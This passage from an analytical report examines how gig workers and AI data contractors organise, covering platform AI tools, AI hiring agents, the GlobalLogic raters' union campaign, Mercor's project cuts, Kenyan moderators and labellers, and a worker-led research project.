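Organisers lost most of what they had built around Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon's reviews were attached to client accounts that no longer accept work. Those reviews, and the hourly rates from browser add-ons, can help workers on other sites only if someone can match an account to a company that hires there. The organisers also lost their contacts with the Amazon managers they had met over three years, and nobody was left to grant the petition on mass rejections.

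The closure also shows a limit on what any petition can win. A platform will not accept a demand that costs more than it earns from staying open. Amazon has not published what it earned from Mechanical Turk, but if the site made little money, Amazon might have preferred shutting it down to granting even a cheap request.

### The platforms' own AI

Freelancers who pay for a platform's AI may gain little once their rivals have it too. Freelancer.com offered its AI Bid Writer at no extra charge to members who paid at least $8.95 a month for up to 100 bids, while free members got six bids. Based on figures from Cui and colleagues, about 0.44 per cent of AI-assisted bids led to a job offer. At that rate, a member who made all 100 bids every month would need more than two months and about $20 in fees to get each offer. Freelancers who spent longer editing the AI's drafts got noticeably more offers,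 but they weren't paid for that time.

AI on the client's side can also waste freelancers' time. Wiles and Horton, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that clients who got AI help with writing job posts posted more jobs but did not make more hires. If those extra posts attract applications, freelancers write more proposals for jobs that nobody will fill. According to Siddiq and Zhang, the same researchers found that AI-drafted posts were more generic and told job seekers less. Upwork shows a client's hire rate beside each post, and that figure becomes more useful when posting a job takes little effort.

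Platforms also decide who appears at the top of a client's list. Freelancer.com ranks bids by reputation, so a freelancer who leaves the platform loses even more if clients now rely on that score. A language model that screens applicants could add a different bias, since Siddiq and Zhang cite a study in which models favored résumés they had written themselves. Freelancers could detect this only by comparing which proposals got replies, just as Uber drivers had to pool their records to see how the company's share of fares varied.

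Freelancers' finished work can help train AI. Imteyaz and colleagues held co-design sessions with 27 freelancers and heard fears that AI tools would reproduce their work without credit. A platform that trained AI on the projects it handled could make each AI attempt cheaper and more likely to succeed, which would lower the limit c/s on freelancers' pay. One designer who withheld a portfolio would barely change the result, so each has little reason to do so, and the client may own the work anyway. A petition for consent or payment would suit this problem better than individual refusals, but the platform would have to give up something valuable to grant it.

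Platforms could also train AI on client ratings and pay data. A system trained on client reviews could steer good freelancers away from bad clients, which would help those who never read reviews. The same system could learn the lowest rate each freelancer has accepted and help clients offer no more than that. Freelancers who share rates in their own anonymous spreadsheet avoid giving the platform data that links their names to their rates.

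### When a software agent does the hiring

Software agents can also act as clients, posting work and choosing whom to hire for a person or company. None of the marketplace studies above separates hiring by agents from hiring by people, but the theory suggests several effects.

AI agents could weaken freelancers' bargaining position by helping clients compare more applicants. Stanton and Thomas attributed part of freelancers' bargaining power to clients considering only about 18 applicants. An agent can read all 63 proposals for a typical coding job and ask every applicant for a lower price. If this cut b from 0.5 to 0.3, pay for the job worth 100 would fall from 60 to 44.

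Client ratings would work well against an AI agent that hires constantly from one account, because it would keep needing workers. But its owner might be able to escape bad ratings by opening a new account after each complaint, which software makes easier. Ratings would therefore need to be tied to the person or company that pays, whichever agent does the hiring.

An AI agent can bargain privately with hundreds of people at once and offer each a different amount. Freelancers who kept their offers to themselves wouldn't notice the differences, but a shared record would show that two people with similar reviews were offered $40 and $25 for the same work. The agent could also read any public record and offer whatever the median suggested people would accept. A record open only to verified freelancers, as Dynamo's member accounts were, would make this harder, though the agent's owner could still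 hire a freelancer to read it.

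## Organising among contractors who train AI models

AI developers need people to write questions and example answers, grade a model's output and correct its mistakes. They usually hire these people through firms such as Outlier (part of Scale AI), Mercor, Appen, Telus and Prolific. Krista Pawloski, writing for In These Times, lists all five as competitors that took business from Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon's organisers have extended their support beyond Mechanical Turk, but pay data, client ratings and petitions are harder to use with these firms.

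The workers range from people with few other sources of income to highly paid professionals. The sociologist Julián Posada has studied Venezuelan data workers, many of whom took up the work while their country's economy was collapsing. In Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, he argues that gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. Brokers pay some professionals $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

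### From AI developer to worker

An AI developer decides what data it wants and hires a contractor to supply it. The contractor recruits the workers, sometimes through a staffing agency that takes its own cut. Google, for example, hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, whose "raters" grade and rewrite answers from Google's AI products. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that raters hired through agencies made about two-thirds as much as direct employees doing the same job, so if a direct employee got $24 an hour, an agency worker would get about $16.

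Client ratings are much less useful when contractors work through an intermediary such as Mercor. Clients on Mechanical Turk could use invented names, and Pawloski guessed one client's identity only after saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. But Turkopticon tied reviews to each client's Amazon ID, so they stayed with the client even if it changed its name. Mercor's contractors may see only a project's code name. They can review Mercor, but it runs projects for many developers, so contractors can learn little about one project from a review of another.

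Pay data go out of date quickly when each project has its own rate and may last only weeks. Many workers have also signed confidentiality agreements, which they fear they will break by discussing a project.

Workers who petition a contractor for higher pay may be asking a company that cannot afford it. Suppose a developer pays a contractor $30 for each hour of work, and the contractor pays the worker $21. The contractor could afford a raise to $25 but not to $35. Only the developer could fund the larger raise, and it can reply that the workers are not its employees. The developer can also move the project to another contractor, so workers who win a raise may lose the work.

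Contractors can also lose access without warning. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, described colleagues who learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning. Anyone who knew their colleagues only through the company's chat channels would lose touch with them at the same time.

### What data workers earn

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

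Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would make $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. The report also lists unpaid training and loss of access to work among the reasons people struggle to make ends meet.

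The union is trying to recruit these workers, so it has an interest in showing that they are badly treated, and workers with complaints are more likely to answer its survey. The sample is also too small to represent the whole workforce. But the median wage is plausible, because GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour, according to Fraizer.

The Egyptian survey by Raymond and colleagues comes from DiPLab, an academic research group that studies digital labour. The researchers posted the questionnaire as a task on two microtask sites, Microworkers and Clickworker, and received 639 complete responses in 2024. It reached people who were still active on those sites, but not those who had given up or lost their accounts. The researchers also held focus groups in 2025.

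Three-quarters of the respondents needed money from platforms to pay their bills, although almost half had another job. Nearly half had earned less than $30 from platforms in the previous month, and only 4 per cent had earned more than $300. Respondents' earnings also varied greatly from month to month.

The report stresses that average monthly earnings of about $59 were less than half of Egypt's minimum wage of $147, but this comparison is misleading because the average respondent worked only 12.3 hours a week. At the reported average of $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month. A shortage of tasks therefore seems to have held down their income at least as much as the hourly rate did, and a higher rate alone would not fix the shortage.

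Respondents also suspected that platforms paid them less because of their nationality. One claimed that work paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Workers could test such claims by sharing pay data across countries, but their online groups are mostly national. Raymond and colleagues found that platforms often punished workers for complaining collectively, though some complaints succeeded.

### The raters of Google's AI

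GlobalLogic's raters began organising in late 2023. About 60 had joined the Alphabet Workers Union by early 2024, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Unlike most people in this report, the raters were employees, and US law protects employees who discuss their pay and act together, even if they have no recognised union.

In January 2025 Ricardo Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal chat channels to send their 1,800 colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. A manager told staff to share jokes and memes but to keep talk of money and benefits for one-on-one conversations. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. The head of human resources replied the next Monday morning,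 and GlobalLogic had fired Levario by 1 p.m. that day.

Union membership then tripled, Fraizer reports. GlobalLogic later fired Michael Bailey, who had shared a recording of a disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. In April the remaining organisers published a letter demanding fairer pay between workers and more job security.

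Google answered that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that Google also said it audited its suppliers. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Press Coverage*. It is unclear whether the union campaign contributed to the layoffs.

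The union filed a charge over Levario's dismissal and the ban with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the right to organise. President Trump had fired a board member in January, which left too few members to decide cases for much of 2025. Another charge over a dismissal followed in May 2025, and the NLRB's case page, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), lists it as open.

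Even if the workers won, GlobalLogic would pay little. The NLRB can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages. A full-time worker on $20 an hour would be owed at most about $42,000 for each year out of work, while a raise of $1 an hour for 1,800 full-time employees would cost $3.7 million a year. The law therefore does little to deter a company that wants to stop a pay campaign.

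Writers and design analysts employed by Accenture Flex, another group of Google's contract staff, voted to join the same union in 2023. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google and Accenture were joint employers and that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain. The decision allows Google to contest its joint employer status in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). A court set aside an earlier, similar ruling about a different group of contractors.

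If the ruling stands, it would give GlobalLogic's raters a precedent for bargaining with Google, which ultimately pays for their work. Otherwise, workers at each of Google's seven to ten AI contractors would probably have to bargain separately, and Google could end its contract with any firm that agreed to pay more.

### Mercor's contractors

Mercor treats the people it hires as independent contractors, so they don't have the raters' legal right to organise. In November 2025 it told thousands of them that Musen, a project for Meta that many had expected to run until the end of the year, was ending. Mercor then offered contractors similar work on a project called Nova for $16 an hour, $5 less than before, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor called some of the reported details inaccurate and said its work was temporary and project-based.

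At its peak, more than 5,000 people worked on Mercor's Musen project. Those who were offered its Nova project could accept a 24 per cent pay cut or go without a project. Mercor could replace anyone who refused alone. It might have struggled to staff Nova if thousands had refused together, but a joint refusal by independent contractors could break competition law unless the labour exemption applied. Contractors complained to reporters, but nobody appears to have negotiated on their behalf.

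A proposed class action filed in Texas in May 2026 alleges that Mercor misclassified its workers as contractors. Morse (2026) reports in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration. Arbitration is private, and companies' terms often require each worker to bring a claim alone. A lawyer might take a $3 million case for 5,000 people owed $600 each, but probably not a case for just one of them. A finding that the workers were employees could also help them claim the right to organise, although US labour law applies its own test of who is an employee.

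Mercor also faced at least seven class actions over a data breach that allegedly exposed contractors' personal information, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). These suits could win compensation for the breach without changing contractors' pay rates or requiring notice before a project ends.

### Moderators and data labellers in Kenya

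Kenyan workers have gone furthest in trying to hold the developer itself responsible. The outsourcing company Sama employed people in Nairobi to remove violent and illegal posts from Facebook. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators whose work served Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes as the first for content moderators in Africa.

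A group of 184 moderators sued Meta and two contractors, alleging that Sama had dismissed them for organising and that Majorel, which took over the work, had refused to hire them. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. Settlement talks failed in October 2023, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the case proceed. The group, by then 187 people, was seeking $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. That is about $8.6 million each, though this is an opening claim rather than a forecast of what they will receive.

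Sama stopped moderating content for Meta and switched to labelling data for Meta's AI. Swedish newspapers then reported that Sama's staff were labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms (HapaKenya, 2026). Meta ended the contract in April 2026, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

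In November, Sama told its creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets. It blamed the lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Losing the Meta contract, which had supported much of its Nairobi operation, must also have hurt the company. Workers who win a judgment against Sama may now collect little, which makes the claim against Meta more important.

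The dispute was still going on that month. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wanted compensation for the workers and tighter rules for outsourcing companies. Fairwork (2025) notes in its report on Sama that Kenya's parliament had been considering a bill that could instead limit such companies' liability for labour abuses.

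Ten data labellers formed a group in late 2023 and wanted a trade union, but found it difficult to set one up in Kenya. In early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead. Its founders had trained thousands of new labellers and still had their contact details, so they could recruit without a platform's help. Most members keep their membership secret for fear of reprisals, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*.

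The association had 1,100 members by June 2026 and had met and trained about 30,000 workers over six months. It also pools pay data, and surveyed Kenyan data workers during the Sama layoffs with WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports average monthly earnings of 26,107 shillings for men and 21,850 for women, or around $200. After adjusting for hours, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, so men's higher earnings may have come partly from longer hours. With only 57 responses, the earnings gap could also be due to chance.

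The association's clearest gain so far is a modest change at CloudFactory, another outsourcing company, which now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. WageIndicator links this change to two years of publicity by the association, though CloudFactory may have had other reasons. The contracts give workers a few months of predictable income, which Mercor's contractors lacked when Musen ended.

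In June 2026 the association joined a coalition of Kenyan platform workers in pressing for the International Labour Organization's new treaty. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) reports that they wanted disputes heard in the country where the work is done, and extra pay for workers whose data trains AI. They also petitioned the Kenyan government to side with them against multinational platforms. The treaty's provisions on local law would partly meet the first demand, but only if Kenya ratifies it.

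### The Data Workers' Inquiry

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers choose the questions and publish the answers themselves, whereas in surveys by unions and academics they answer someone else's questions. The sociologist Milagros Miceli leads the project, which began publishing in 2024 and draws on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Its supporters include the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

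The project pays data workers to act as researchers. Each picks a problem in their own workplace or community, interviews colleagues and decides how to present the findings. Academics help with method and editing. The results include written reports, podcasts and films. One Kenyan inquiry covers what happened to workers when Scale AI's platform Remotasks closed to them. Another collects accounts of trauma and drug use among people who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi.

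Researchers who used to do this work can find people whom an outside researcher would never hear of, and they know which questions are dangerous to answer under a confidentiality agreement. Interviews also reveal things that hourly rates don't, such as why people stay in work that harms them. But the researchers find participants through their own contacts, so their findings don't show how common a problem is. Researchers who publish under their own names also take a risk that most members of the Data Labelers Association have chosen to avoid.

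Like a petition, an inquiry has no direct power over a developer. It can provide witnesses and evidence to journalists, lawmakers and lawyers, and it can connect workers who did not know each other. These benefits are hard to measure, and nobody has shown that an inquiry raised pay.

### Does scarce expertise give workers more power?

A radiologist or lawyer should be harder to replace than someone who labels images, and the rates suggest that developers know this.

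| Worker | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian microtask workers | $1.22 on average | Raymond and colleagues |
| US data workers | $15 median | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic's general raters | from $16 | Fraizer |
| GlobalLogic's "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate | $20 or more | Fraizer |
| Professionals hired through brokers | $150 or more for some | Bianet |

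Some advertisements offer even higher pay. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports that advertised pay varies widely between specialisms. Advertised maximums can be misleading because few people may earn them and the work may last only a few hours.

High pay also doesn't necessarily mean strong bargaining power. In the formula w = o + b(A − o), suppose a lawyer could earn 150 an hour elsewhere (o), the work is worth 300 to the developer (A), and the lawyer's bargaining power (b) is 0.3. The lawyer's rate (w) is then 195. If a general rater could earn 14 elsewhere, the work is worth 40, and b is 0.1, the rater gets 16.60. The lawyer is paid almost twelve times as much, but 150 of the 195 is what other clients would pay. If developers found other lawyers and b fell to 0.1, the lawyer's rate would still be 165.

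GlobalLogic's super raters, who lacked other job offers, usually had advanced degrees but earned only a few dollars more than general raters for much the same work. A rare qualification gives workers bargaining power only if other employers want it. Professionals who took up AI training because they couldn't find other work therefore have less bargaining power than their qualifications suggest.

Contractors with scarce expertise are probably also less likely to act collectively, as Latif argued about highly rated freelancers. Brokers' projects separate professionals by field, so a few dozen radiologists on one project may never meet the lawyers on another. Experts get better rates but no more say over how a project is run or when it ends.

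### Does training a model make its trainers easier to replace?

Developers can use raters' grades to build systems that grade answers automatically. Internal documents reviewed by *Wired* suggest that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to automate rating, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 per cent thought it would replace other people's.

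The documents are stronger evidence than the survey because workers can't see a developer's plans. But the documents do not establish that automation caused the layoffs. GlobalLogic was cutting staff during a pay dispute, and a developer can end a project for many reasons.

In the bargaining formula, a model that can do the grading lowers A, the most a developer will pay a person to do it, just as AI tools lower A for logos and product descriptions. But developers then want help with whatever the model still gets wrong. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to the blog Law in Action, the year it ended Musen. Advertised rates for professionals were still high in October 2026. So far, training seems to have made particular tasks and workers replaceable faster than it has reduced overall demand for trainers. That could change if models begin to produce good training material in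 most fields without human help.

Withholding work would be a strong threat if enough trainers did it before a project was finished. But one person's refusal makes almost no difference, because a broker can easily find a replacement. Once the developer has the data, refusing achieves nothing, because the developer can keep training the model on it.

Constant turnover is an immediate problem for organisers. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters when Levario sent out the pay survey in January 2025, and about 1,400 by May. Workers also move between employers, so a campaign tied to one contractor has to recruit again when its members leave. The Data Labelers Association avoids part of this problem because a labeller who loses a project can remain a member.
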